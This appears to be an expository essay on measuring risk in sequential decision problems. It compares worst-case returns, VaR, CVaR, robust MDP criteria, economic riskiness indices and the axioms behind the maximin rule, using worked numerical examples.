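# Worst-case returns as a measure of risk in sequential decisions

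## Policies, returns and the meanings of "worst case"

In a sequential decision problem, a person or machine acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate payoff and the situations that follow. Examples include running a reservoir and treating a patient over several years. Because chance also affects what happens, the same way of acting can turn out well on one occasion and badly on another. The usual measure of a way of acting is its average total payoff, which is enough for many purposes. But a way of acting with a good average can still carry a small chance of disaster, so anyone who worries about floods or side effects also wants a measure of risk.

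Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, remark that risk is hard to define generically because it generally depends on the decision problem. They work in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives, and such a program needs a numerical measure of risk. They therefore assume that the worst returns a policy can achieve are the right basis for assessing risk, and they build an objective that combines those returns with the average. What this assumption implies depends on the meaning of "worst", which researchers use in three senses that can rank the same two policies differently.

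### One choice, two plans

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every pair of state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the simplest kind, the action depends only on the current state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, also allows policies whose action depends on the whole history or on a random draw.

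The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. In long or endless problems, later rewards usually count for less. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t before it is added, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops. For a fixed policy, the MDP gives a probability to every possible run, and so to every possible return. These probabilities form the return distribution. The classical objective uses only the mean of this distribution, called the expected return, and the best policy is the one that maximizes it.

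*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) gives a small example. An agent first chooses whether to invest in protection. Investing leads to a state in which it can only operate cautiously, and skipping the investment leads to one in which it can only operate aggressively. Chance then determines the outcome. Because the agent has only one real choice, there are two policies, a protected plan and an unprotected plan. The protected plan returns 20 in total with probability 0.99 and −110 with probability 0.01. The unprotected plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1.

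### Four scores for the same plans

A risk measure expresses the risk in a return distribution as a single number. The scores below count rewards, so a higher number is better. Researchers in finance and control engineering often count losses or costs instead, which reverses the signs and puts the worst outcomes in the upper tail. Each score applies once, at the start, to the return of the whole run. Time consistency concerns whether policies keep the same ranking once the run is under way.

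The mean return is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−110) = 18.7 for the protected plan and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−100) = 26 for the unprotected plan, so protection lowers the mean return.

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the lower tail. At the 10% level, it is the lowest return z for which the probability of getting z or less reaches 10%. The protected plan's VaR is 20, because its disaster has a probability of only 1% and the cumulative probability doesn't reach 10% until a return of 20. The unprotected plan's VaR is −100, because the probability of its disaster is enough to reach 10%.

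Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average return within the lower tail. The worst 10% of the protected plan consists of the 1% disaster and nine percentage points of ordinary outcomes, so its CVaR is (0.01 × (−110) + 0.09 × 20) / 0.10 = 7. The worst 10% of the unprotected plan consists entirely of disasters, so its CVaR is −100.

Last, the worst-case return is the lowest return that has more than zero probability.

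| Score | Protected plan | Unprotected plan | Plan that comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.7 | 26 | Unprotected |
| 10% VaR | 20 | −100 | Protected |
| 10% CVaR | 7 | −100 | Protected |
| Worst-case return | −110 | −100 | Unprotected |

Someone who ranks plans by worst-case return skips protection, accepting a disaster that is ten times as likely because it is 10 units milder. The criterion ignores a disaster's probability as long as it is above zero, so the ranking would be the same if the protected plan's disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance. Ranking by mean return gives the same order, which is awkward for the worst-case criterion, given its reputation for extreme caution.

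In long problems, the literal worst case can be a run so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. Suppose the agent faces the problem twenty times, with independent outcomes, and uses the same plan each time. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18% with protection and about 88% without. The worst-case total is −2,200 with protection and −2,000 without, so the unprotected plan still has the better worst case. But each of those totals requires a disaster all twenty times, which has a probability of 10^−40 with protection and 10^−20 without.

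VaR responds to the probability of bad returns but not to how severe they are, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002) list among its deficiencies in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. If the protected plan's −110 were changed to −1,000,000, its 10% VaR would stay at 20, while its 10% CVaR would drop to about −99,982.

VaR's ranking of the two plans also depends on which quantile defines it. The unprotected plan's disaster has a probability of exactly 10%, so the distribution jumps from −100 to 40 at the edge of the tail. The definition above picks −100, but Acerbi and Tasche distinguish a lower and an upper quantile and base VaR on the upper one. The unprotected plan then scores 40 and the protected plan still scores 20, which reverses the ranking. CVaR is the same with either quantile.

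### Averaging the tail

Théate and Ernst write CVaR as a conditional expectation, as its name suggests, namely the expected return given that the return is at or below the VaR. For a continuous distribution, where no single return has positive probability, this formula always agrees with the average over the worst share of probability. The two can differ when some returns have positive probability. The protected plan's 10% VaR is 20, and all of its possible returns are at or below 20, so the condition excludes nothing and the formula gives the plain mean of 18.7 instead of 7. For the unprotected plan, both methods give −100, because the returns at or below its VaR make up exactly 10% of the probability.

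Acerbi and Tasche settle the matter with a definition that works for any distribution with a finite mean. Write G for the return, α for the share of probability in the tail and q for the VaR at that level. Then

CVaR = (1/α) × [ E(G counted only where G ≤ q) + q × (α − P(G ≤ q)) ].

The second term removes the surplus probability at the edge of the tail. For the protected plan the bracket is 18.7 + 20 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.7, and dividing by 0.1 gives 7. They also prove that repeated runs of the plan would give the same value. In 1,000 runs of the protected plan, the worst hundred returns will typically include about ten disasters and about ninety returns of 20, for an average near 7. As the number of runs grows, the average of the worst tenth converges to 7.

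The choice of formula matters to anyone who adjusts the tail level. Widening the tail from 1% to 1.1% raises the protected plan's score from −110 to 18.7 under the conditional formula, but only to about −98 under the tail average. Acerbi and Tasche show that the tail average never jumps as the level changes, which is useful because the level is usually a matter of judgement.

The choice of tail size can still change which plan is preferred. At a 100% tail, CVaR is the mean, and as the tail shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst-case return. In the protection problem, the protected plan has the higher CVaR for tails between about 1.1% and 63.5% of the probability. Outside that range, including at both extremes, the unprotected plan has the higher CVaR. Théate and Ernst describe tails generally between 0% and 10%, so two people who both follow their advice could choose different plans.

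### Three meanings of "worst case"

The first, literal meaning is the lowest possible return. In an MDP with known probabilities, this is the worst-case return of the table. Control engineers have a version that needs no probabilities, which Wang and Chapman (2021) describe in their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*. The designer sets bounds on outside disturbances, such as the wind and rain that affect a reservoir, and judges a policy by the highest total cost that any disturbances within the bounds could cause. The result is only as reliable as the bounds. Wang and Chapman consider the method suitable when the designer can state the bounds with enough certainty, when the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and when the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Aerospace engineers have applied it with great success.

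The second meaning is the lower tail, where "worst" covers a stated share of the probability, and both the severity and the likelihood of outcomes can matter. Théate and Ernst use this meaning when they measure risk with VaR and CVaR. Their phrase about the worst returns achievable by a policy, however, fits the literal minimum equally well. On the protection problem with a 10% tail, the two readings lead to opposite decisions about whether to buy protection.

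The third meaning concerns the model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an ordinary MDP requires precisely known transition probabilities, which is a restrictive assumption when the probabilities come from limited data. A robust MDP replaces them with an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities considered plausible. The policy is then judged by its lowest expected return over that set. Grand-Clément calls this the "worst-case return", which can be confused with the literal minimum. The term in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), "robust expected return", is clearer because the quantity still averages over chance outcomes and takes the minimum only over models.

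Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes chance with known probabilities from model uncertainty, which is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. More data can reduce model uncertainty but not chance. The robust criterion guards against model uncertainty and is neutral towards chance. Rigter finds it natural when the same policy will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out and a mistaken model is the main remaining concern.

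In the protection problem, the probabilities are known, so the uncertainty set has a single member and the robust expected returns are just the means, 18.7 with protection and 26 without. An agent using this supposedly pessimistic criterion would therefore choose no protection. Now suppose the agent thinks either plan's disaster could be up to twice as likely as stated. At the bad end of that range, the protected plan has an expected return of 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × (−110) = 17.4, and the unprotected plan has 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−100) = 12. The agent would now choose protection because it doubts the model, since its attitude to luck has not changed.

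The second and third meanings are still mathematically related. Grand-Clément states the standard theorem that CVaR equals the lowest expected return over all altered probabilities that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. At the 10% level, an outcome can become at most ten times as likely. Raising the protected plan's disaster probability from 1% to 10% gives an expected return of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−110) = 7, the CVaR from the table. Raising the unprotected plan's disaster probability from 10% to 100% gives −100. Doubling the disaster probabilities, as in the previous paragraph, corresponds to a 50% tail.

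The identity lets researchers use methods from one problem on the other, but the two worries are still different. A person who knows the odds exactly can still fear the worst outcomes, and the altered probabilities then give bad luck more weight without implying that the odds might be wrong. The sets of allowed probabilities also differ in shape when there are several random steps. For CVaR, the factor of 1/α limits the run as a whole, so making bad luck more likely at one step leaves less room to do so at the next. In the robust MDPs that are easiest to solve, each state has its own separate uncertainty set, so the model can be as bad as the set permits at every step.

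## Why no single definition of risk fits every decision problem

Choosing among the three meanings of "worst case" only makes sense if risk means bad returns, and common definitions are broader. Wang and Chapman quote a dictionary definition of risk, "possibility of loss or injury", and one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The ISO definition is more general because it covers ignorance as well as chance, includes effects that are not harmful, and applies to any objective. It suits the early stage of a project, when people list everything that could upset the plan but do not yet have probabilities.

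To measure a policy's risk, someone must first decide what counts as harm, what baseline to measure it from, how to weigh its probability against its severity, what period to consider, and whether not knowing the probabilities also counts as risk. Different problems call for different choices, and the resulting measures can rank even very simple gambles differently.

### Three gambles with a mean of zero

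Gamble A pays +10 or −10 with equal probability. Gamble B pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −99 otherwise. Gamble C pays −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 otherwise. All three have a mean of zero, so the expected return gives no reason to prefer one to another. Besides the measures from the previous section, the table includes the probability of a loss and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For B the variance is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99.

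| Measure | A | B | C | Riskiest to safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 99 | 9 | A, B, C |
| Probability of loss | 50% | 1% | 90% | C, A, B |
| Worst outcome | −10 | −99 | −1 | B, A, C |
| 10% VaR | −10 | +1 | −1 | A, C, B |
| 10% CVaR | −10 | −9 | −1 | A, B, C |

Each gamble is the riskiest by at least one measure. Which measure to use depends on what the numbers represent. Suppose they are minutes to spare before a train leaves. Missing the train by one minute is as bad as missing it by 99, so the probability of loss is the sensible measure and C is easily the riskiest. Now suppose they are thousands of dollars and the gambler has savings of $50,000. Only B can wipe out the savings, which is a reason to look at the worst outcome. If the numbers are deviations from the flow rate that a machine needs, too much may do as much harm as too little, and variance is a natural choice.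 A farmer who keeps a reserve for bad seasons will want to know the average loss in those seasons, which depends on the lower tail of the distribution.

Variance and CVaR give the same order here, but they measure different things. Reversing the signs of C, so that it pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, leaves the variance at 9 but lowers the 10% CVaR from −1 to −9. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) objects to variance because it "also penalizes upside".

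The CVaR ranking depends on the size of the tail, as it did for the protected and unprotected plans. For any tail share α of at least 1%, B's CVaR is 1 − 1/α, which is −9 at 10% and −19 at 5%. When the tail is below about 9.1%, B replaces A as the riskiest gamble, and the ranking matches the one by worst outcome. When the tail is above 50%, C becomes riskier than B, and the ranking matches the one by 10% VaR. So even someone who defines risk by the lower tail can get three different rankings of these gambles.

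### Harm outside the return

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue that some harms do not belong in the return at all. They describe a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from it when human lives are at stake. Instead they mark certain states of the MDP as error states, which end the run. The risk of policy π from a starting state x is the probability of ever reaching one:

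ρ^π(x) = P(x_i ∈ Φ for some step i | x_0 = x),

where x_i is the state at step i and Φ is the set of error states. The user sets a ceiling ω on this probability, and the aim is the highest expected return among the policies that respect the ceiling.

Defining risk as the probability of reaching an error state makes it easy to compute, because that probability can be written as an expected total. If a run receives a penalty of 1 when it reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, its expected penalty equals the probability of an error. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximizes the expected return, weighted by a factor ξ, minus this risk. It starts with ξ at zero, which yields roughly the safest policy, and raises ξ until the risk would exceed the allowed limit.

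One test of the method uses a tank that collects a random inflow and feeds a distillation column. The column works best at a feed rate of 0.8. At each of 16 steps, the controller picks an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05, and its reward is minus the squared difference between that outflow and 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and an error occurs if it leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

The policy of always choosing 0.8 earns a return of zero, the highest possible, on every run. Its variance is therefore zero, and its worst-case return, VaR and CVaR are all as good as they could be. But the inflow is heavy at the start, and on average it brings the level to 0.74 after four steps. With the inflow distribution that Geibel and Wysotzki use, the level is over the limit at that point in about 30% of runs. They also applied an earlier algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch, whose risk setting ranges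 from risk-seeking through neutral to worst-case, and it found the constant policy at every setting. Geibel and Wysotzki's own method made the feed less steady in order to protect the tank. The average total squared deviation was about 0.008 with a 20% ceiling on the error probability and 0.02 with a 10% ceiling.

A defender of worst-case returns can reply that the reward was badly chosen, since subtracting a large penalty for leaving the permitted range would make the constant policy's worst return very low. Geibel and Wysotzki consider this option and show that when return and risk use the same discounting, their weighted objective amounts to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. They object that a penalty alone leaves the error probability unknown, so nobody can hold it to a stated limit.

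A penalty also does little to help the worst-case return distinguish between policies. In another of their tasks, an agent crosses a six-by-six grid with error squares along two edges, and 21% of its moves go in a wrong direction. Every policy has the same worst outcome, so the worst-case return gives no reason to prefer a careful route. A lower-tail measure of the penalized return would do better, because it changes with the error probability until errors make up the whole tail.

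Error-state risk, however, ignores severity. A tank slightly over its limit counts the same as one that floods the building. The definition suits failures that are all or nothing, or nearly so, and it requires someone to decide in advance which states count as errors.

### Reference points, periods and ignorance

Aumann and Serrano (2007), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, use an insurance example to show that measured risk can depend heavily on the reference point. A premium of $100 covers a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. Measured from current wealth, going uninsured yields either zero or −$20,000, with a mean of −$20. Measured from wealth after paying the premium, it yields a gain of $100 with probability 0.999 and a loss of $19,900 otherwise, with a mean of +$80. The person ends up with the same amounts of money either way, yet the index that Aumann and Serrano propose is infinite when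 measured from current wealth and $7,491 when measured from insured wealth. They prefer to measure from insured wealth because the person must either pay the premium or take the gamble, and so cannot keep their current wealth for certain.

Variance avoids the problem because it always measures from the mean. But adding a guaranteed bonus to a gamble doesn't change its variance, so both versions count as equally risky. Aumann and Serrano consider this a serious fault, because the version with the bonus is sure to pay more. It might not matter to an engineer who only wants a steady flow.

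Risk also depends on the period over which it is measured. In *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) study a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin and stops at zero. They define risk as the probability of going bankrupt within k tosses. For a gambler who starts with $3, this probability is zero for two tosses, 12.5% for three and about 76% for a hundred. With no limit on the number of tosses, it is 100% for any starting sum. The gamble itself does not determine k, so whoever measures the risk has to choose it.

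Di Castro and colleagues point out that variance is misleading in this gambling problem. A gambler who is almost out of money is likely to stop soon, so the high-risk states have low variance. The worst-case return is also misleading if the return is the money won or lost. Over a hundred $1 tosses, a gambler with $3 can lose only $3, while a gambler with $200 can lose $100 but cannot go bankrupt. If the return is final wealth instead, the worst cases are $0 and $100, which correctly identifies the poorer gambler as the one at risk. The worst-case rule therefore ranks the two gamblers in opposite orders depending on whether the return is a change in wealth or a level of wealth.

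Model uncertainty also complicates the choice of definition. Petrik describes a grower who decides each season which pesticide to use and how much, without knowing how the pests respond to it. The weather varies from season to season, but the pests' unknown response stays the same. Nearly all the formal definitions, including the ambitious ones below, take the probabilities as given, so they measure only the risk from chance and leave out the risk that the model is wrong.

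### A partial ordering

Faced with this much disagreement, one can look for comparisons that everyone should accept. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, ask when an outcome Y is riskier than an outcome X with the same mean, and they start from four intuitive answers:

- Y is X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the value of X.
- Every risk-averse person prefers X to Y.
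- Y has more weight in the tails, because some probability has moved outward from the centre without changing the mean.
- Y has the greater variance.

A risk-averse person here has a concave utility function, so each extra dollar adds no more satisfaction than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that the definitions of risk based on noise, risk aversion and tail weight all give the same ordering, which differs from the one given by variance.

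Gamble A is gamble C with noise added. Suppose someone plays C and must then swap the result for a lottery ticket that pays +10 or −10 and is worth the same on average. A result of −1 is swapped for a ticket with a 45% chance of +10, and a result of +9 for one with a 95% chance. The overall chance of ending with +10 is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5, the same as in gamble A. No risk-averse person therefore prefers A to C.

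We can test any pair of gambles, X and Y, by calculating how far each falls short of a threshold y on average, counting zero whenever the gamble reaches y. Y is riskier than X if its average shortfall is at least as large at every threshold. Rothschild and Stiglitz write this as a condition on the cumulative distributions F of X and G of Y: the integral of G − F up to y is never negative and ends at zero, which guarantees equal means.

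The test cannot rank gambles A and B. At a threshold of −10, the average shortfall is zero for A and 0.89 for B, but at +1 it is 5.5 for A and only 1 for B. A risk-averse person who fears only extreme losses will therefore choose A, while one who minds ordinary losses will choose B. The test cannot rank B and C either. At −1 the average shortfall is 0.98 for B and zero for C, but at +1 it is 1 for B and 1.8 for C. Of the three pairs, the theory ranks only A and C. Variance ranks all three, but risk aversion in general does not justify ranking A as riskier than B because its variance is 100 and B's is 99.

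The one firm ranking is still a useful check on other measures. A is riskier than C by variance, worst outcome, VaR and CVaR. Only the probability of loss reverses the order, and the missed train explains why. Someone due to arrive a minute late loses nothing more by arriving even later, so they benefit from noise that might get them there on time. Their utility is not concave, because the harm does not grow with the delay. Even this ranking therefore depends on assuming concave utility, which does not hold in some problems.

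The ordering's requirement of equal means is a more practical obstacle, because policies in an MDP usually differ in expected return, as the protected and unprotected plans did. The ordering also compares only single outcomes, though a later paper with the same main title, *Increasing risk*, extends the conditions to random processes that unfold over time.

### An index based on risk aversion

Economists had long measured how averse people are to risk. Aumann and Serrano set out to measure the risk itself, by assigning each gamble a number that is the same for everyone. They compare this number to the temperature of a room, which is the same for everyone in it even if only some of them find it too cold.

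Their index rests on two axioms. Duality concerns two people, one of whom is uniformly more risk-averse: whenever this person accepts a gamble at some level of wealth, the other would accept it at any level. If the more risk-averse person accepts a gamble, the axiom requires the other to accept every less risky gamble. Positive homogeneity requires that doubling the stakes doubles the riskiness. Aumann and Serrano prove that, apart from the choice of unit, only one index satisfies both. The riskiness of a gamble g is the positive number R that solves

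E[e^(−g/R)] = 1.

The formula can be interpreted through the choices of people whose risk aversion does not change with their wealth. Such a person has utility −e^(−αw) at wealth w, where α is the strength of their risk aversion, and accepts g when E[e^(−αg)] is below 1. If the gamble has a positive mean, someone with a small enough α accepts it. As α rises, the losses weigh more heavily, until at some value the person is indifferent. R is one divided by that value. For an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, R is about $2,100. For a gamble with a normal distribution, R is the variance divided by twice the mean, so ranking normal gambles with equal means by variance is correct on this theory too.

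Aumann and Serrano's index of riskiness can rank gambles in the opposite order from their worst-case returns. They compare an even chance of −3 or +5 with a gamble that pays −1 with probability 7/8 and +15 with probability 1/8. Both have a mean of 1. The index is 7.7 for the first gamble and 9.2 for the second, even though the first can lose three times as much. A sufficiently risk-averse person prefers the second, because the possible loss of 3 outweighs everything else. Aumann and Serrano take this to show that riskiness and desirability are different things. But the people who would most want a warning about risk go by the worst outcome here, and if they followed the index they would choose the gamble with the larger possible loss.

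More strangely, the index stays the same if a gamble takes place only with probability p and otherwise nothing happens, however small p is. Aumann and Serrano defend this by noting that anyone who maximizes expected utility will accept the diluted gamble exactly when they would accept the original. That is true of acceptance, but a plant manager who makes a hazardous process a hundred times rarer, and gives up its profits in proportion, would still expect a risk measure to change, as the error-state probability does. The index also stays the same when someone plays independent copies of a gamble and adds up the results, whereas the worst-case loss grows with every copy.

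The axioms apply only to gambles with a positive mean and some possibility of loss. Aumann and Serrano set the index to infinity when the mean is zero or negative, because no risk-averse person would accept such a gamble. A, B and C are therefore all infinitely risky, and the index cannot distinguish them. Schnytzer and Westreich, in *A General Index of Inherent Risk*, construct an index that also covers negative means and apply it to roulette and horse betting. Schreiber (2013), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, applies a similar duality principle to relative rather than absolute returns and obtains a different index. So even people who accept the duality idea must first decide whether to state the gamble in absolute or relative returns.

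### Wealth and bankruptcy

Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, also want a measure that depends only on the gamble, but they define it through the critical wealth below which accepting that gamble becomes risky. In their setting, a person faces a long series of gambles and can accept or refuse each one, but cannot borrow. Bankruptcy means that wealth shrinks towards zero.

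Take an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100. For a person with wealth W, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + 120/W and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 100/W. In a long series there will be about as many wins as losses, so the product of the two factors decides whether wealth grows or shrinks. The break-even point is where the product equals 1:

(1 + 120/W)(1 − 100/W) = 1
20/W − 12,000/W² = 0
W = 600.

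For a person with $600, winning $120 multiplies wealth by 1.2 and losing $100 multiplies it by 5/6, so one win and one loss cancel out. At $1,000 the product of the two factors is 1.008, and wealth grows. At $300 the factors are 1.4 and 2/3, so one win and one loss reduce wealth by about 7%. Someone who keeps accepting gambles that large relative to their wealth will end up with almost nothing, even though each gamble has a positive mean. This argument assumes that the same gamble can recur at smaller stakes as the person gets poorer. For a gamble g with any number of outcomes, the critical wealth R, which is $600 in this example, usually solves E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0. A person who refuses every gamble whose critical wealth exceeds their own wealth avoids bankruptcy with probability one.

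The worst outcome has a special role in this measure because losing everything ends the series. The critical wealth is never below the largest possible loss. In the insurance example, the critical wealth for going uninsured is about $20,039, barely above the possible loss of $19,900, while Aumann and Serrano's index is $7,491. For a gamble equally likely to yield any amount between −$100 and +$200, the critical wealth is exactly $100. Wealth would already grow on average at that level, so only the largest loss sets the limit. Foster and Hart thus give a reason to consider the worst outcome that does not depend on anyone's temperament, because nobody can win back a loss without the means to keep playing.

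The critical wealth, like Aumann and Serrano's index, is infinite for a gamble with a mean of zero. Adding a small amount to every outcome of A, B and C makes both measures finite.

| Sum added to every outcome | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | Aumann and Serrano | 5,000 | 4,983 | 447 |
| $0.01 | Foster and Hart | 5,000 | 5,015 | 445 |
| $0.50 | Aumann and Serrano | 100 | 129 | 5.9 |
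| $0.50 | Foster and Hart | 100 | 169 | 3.9 |

With one cent added to every gamble, the two measures rank the riskiness of A and B differently. With fifty cents added, both rank B first, so Aumann and Serrano's ranking has changed even though every gamble received the same bonus. Both results are valid. Aumann and Serrano measure how risk-averse a person can be and still accept a gamble, while Foster and Hart measure how much wealth a person needs to keep accepting gambles safely.

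Foster and Hart's assumptions fit an investor who lives off a fund and makes many bets. They fit less well when someone with a salary considers a single bet, because future pay can make up the loss. Both indices also require outcomes in money or something that adds up like money. A doctor choosing between treatments would first have to put side effects and years of life on such a scale, but much of the disagreement over which treatment is better is about how to weigh one against the other.

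### A general concept or a general measure?

Théate and Ernst's remark that risk depends on the decision problem can be read in two ways. The stronger reading is that there is no general concept of risk, and the word refers to several unrelated things. This reading has some support, because variance and error-state risk have no quantity in common. Variance counts better-than-expected returns as risk, while error-state risk can ignore the return completely.

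The evidence better supports the weaker reading, that there is a general concept of risk but no general measure. The disagreements above come from facts about the problem that people can state. Once we know whether the numbers are minutes before a train or thousands of dollars out of limited savings, it is fairly clear which measures are suitable. That would be hard to explain if there were no shared idea of what the measures are for. The ISO phrase is a rough statement of that idea, though some find it too broad, since a pleasant surprise is also an effect of uncertainty. No formula can supply the objective. Axioms, including those about how risks combine, can narrow the choice of measure, but they too need a reason to apply to the problem at hand. Evidence about what people call risky cannot settle the choice alone either, because people may have different objectives in mind.

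Rothschild and Stiglitz concede that no definition can be proved better than another, but they deny that this is "a license for agnosticism". A definition can still be wrong for a given problem, as the worst-case return is for the tank. Théate and Ernst's remark therefore does not support their own assumption in particular. If risk depends on the problem, measuring it by the worst returns must be justified for each problem, and much of that justification concerns the reward. If the reward leaves out the overflow, no part of the return distribution will show it. It is reasonable to look for risk in the worst returns when the return includes every harm that matters and lower returns really are worse.

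## Axiomatic arguments for and against judging a choice by its worst outcome

The assumption that risk lies in the worst returns is easiest to examine in a single choice, where a person picks one option, chance settles the outcome and no further decisions follow. One argument for the assumption has three premises:

- The return records everything that matters about the outcome.
- Risk concerns bad outcomes, not how much outcomes vary.
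- There is no agreed rate of exchange between the size of a disaster and its probability.

If the return records everything that matters, a measure of risk can depend on the return alone. If risk concerns bad outcomes, the measure can also ignore good returns. And if nobody can say how much rarer a disaster must be to make up for being worse, it seems prudent to ignore probability and compare the lowest returns.

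### Testing the premises

The return can leave out a harm, as it did for the overflowing tank, or penalize it too little. Suppose a courier firm scores each trip as minus the minutes taken, and subtracts another 5 if the courier hits a pedestrian. The route past a school takes 10 minutes, with a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The ring road takes 12 minutes, or 30 in a traffic jam, which happens on 10% of trips. The worst returns are −15 past the school and −30 on the ring road, so a courier who chooses by the worst return drives past the school.

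The same example shows an advantage of the worst-case rule. Once the penalty exceeds 20, an accident is the worst outcome and the rule favours the ring road, whereas the expected return favours it only above 380. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) points out that the rule depends only on the order of the payoffs. It therefore still works when the penalty for a harm is set far too low, as long as the harm ranks last.

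The premise that risk concerns bad outcomes is sound for most problems, and where too much of something is as bad as too little, the return can be designed to penalize both. But the premise only rules out measures such as variance, which count unusually good returns as risk. It doesn't show that risk should be measured by the worst return, because the probability of a loss and the average shortfall below a target also concern bad outcomes.

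The premise about rates of exchange plausibly describes a disagreement, since people differ over whether a 1% chance of losing 100 is better or worse than a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. But it doesn't follow that we should ignore the probabilities. Ranking options by the size of the loss alone is itself an extreme rate of exchange, because the slightest increase in severity then outweighs any reduction in probability. The premise would equally support ranking by probability alone, as error-state risk does. At most it supports a cautious partial ranking, in which one option is less risky than another if its disaster is both milder and rarer. That ranking cannot compare the protected and unprotected plans, because protection makes the disaster rarer but slightly worse.

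The argument does better when nobody knows the probabilities, since there is then nothing to weigh against severity.

### Choosing without probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule in the 1940s. Under this rule, the decision-maker finds each option's lowest payoff over the possible states of the world and chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces the rule to John von Neumann's theory of games, with Nature as an opponent who picks the worst state for the decision-maker.

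A state here can be an unknown fact rather than a random outcome. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) applies Wald's approach to several probability models by taking the worst expected loss among them, which gives the robust criterion described earlier.

Nature isn't really hostile, so the rule needs a better justification than the game. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, looked for one by studying the axioms behind several rules, and published the work as a book chapter in 1954. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates the results. The axioms for maximin are, in plain words:

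- **Ordering.** The rule ranks all the options consistently, and adding another option does not change the ranking of the rest.
- **Symmetry.** The labels of the states and options do not matter.
- **Strong domination.** If one option pays more than another in every state, the rule does not choose the second.
- **Continuity.** If an option is among the best in every one of a series of problems whose payoffs converge, it is among the best in the limit.
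- **Column duplication.** Splitting a state into two states with the same payoffs changes nothing.
- **Convexity.** If two options are both best, an option that pays halfway between them in every state is also best.

Milnor proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms. Part of the reason is that only the lowest and highest payoffs can matter under them, as a small example shows. With two states, symmetry makes the payoffs (0, 8) and (8, 0) equally good. Splitting the second state turns them into (0, 8, 8) and (8, 0, 0), which column duplication keeps equally good. By symmetry, (8, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 8), so (0, 8, 8) is as good as (0, 0, 8). Any option (0, x, 8), with x between 0 and 8, lies between those two and must be equally good. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives this argument as a simplified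 version of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

Convexity then makes the highest payoff irrelevant. The options (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good, so (0, 4, 4), which lies halfway between them, is at least as good. It cannot be better, because (0, 8, 8) pays at least as much in every state and is only as good as (0, 0, 8). Lowering the highest payoff from 8 to 4 therefore makes no difference. The same steps can be repeated to halve it indefinitely, so by continuity (0, 0, 8) is no better than a certain 0.

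Two rival rules, Hurwicz's criterion and the Laplace rule, satisfy most of the same axioms. Hurwicz's criterion ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs. The Laplace rule gives every state the same probability and ranks options by their average payoff. The rules differ on column duplication, convexity and a further axiom, column linearity, under which adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state does not change the ranking.

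| Axiom | Maximin | Hurwicz | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column duplication | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Convexity | Satisfies | Violates, if the best payoff has any weight | Satisfies |
| Column linearity | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |

The choice between maximin and Laplace thus depends on whether column duplication or column linearity matters more. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option that pays (8, 2) with one that pays (1, 7). The averages are 5 and 4, so the Laplace rule favours the first option. Splitting the second state into two states with the same payoffs changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the Laplace rule then favours the second option. Maximin favours the first option in both cases.

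Adding the same bonus to both options in one state can reverse maximin's ranking of them. Maximin ranks an option that pays 1 in each of two states, written (1, 1), above (0, 5). If the first state now pays an extra 10 whatever the person chooses, the payoffs become (11, 1) and (10, 5), and maximin ranks the second option higher. A bonus that does not depend on the choice seems to give no reason to reverse it.

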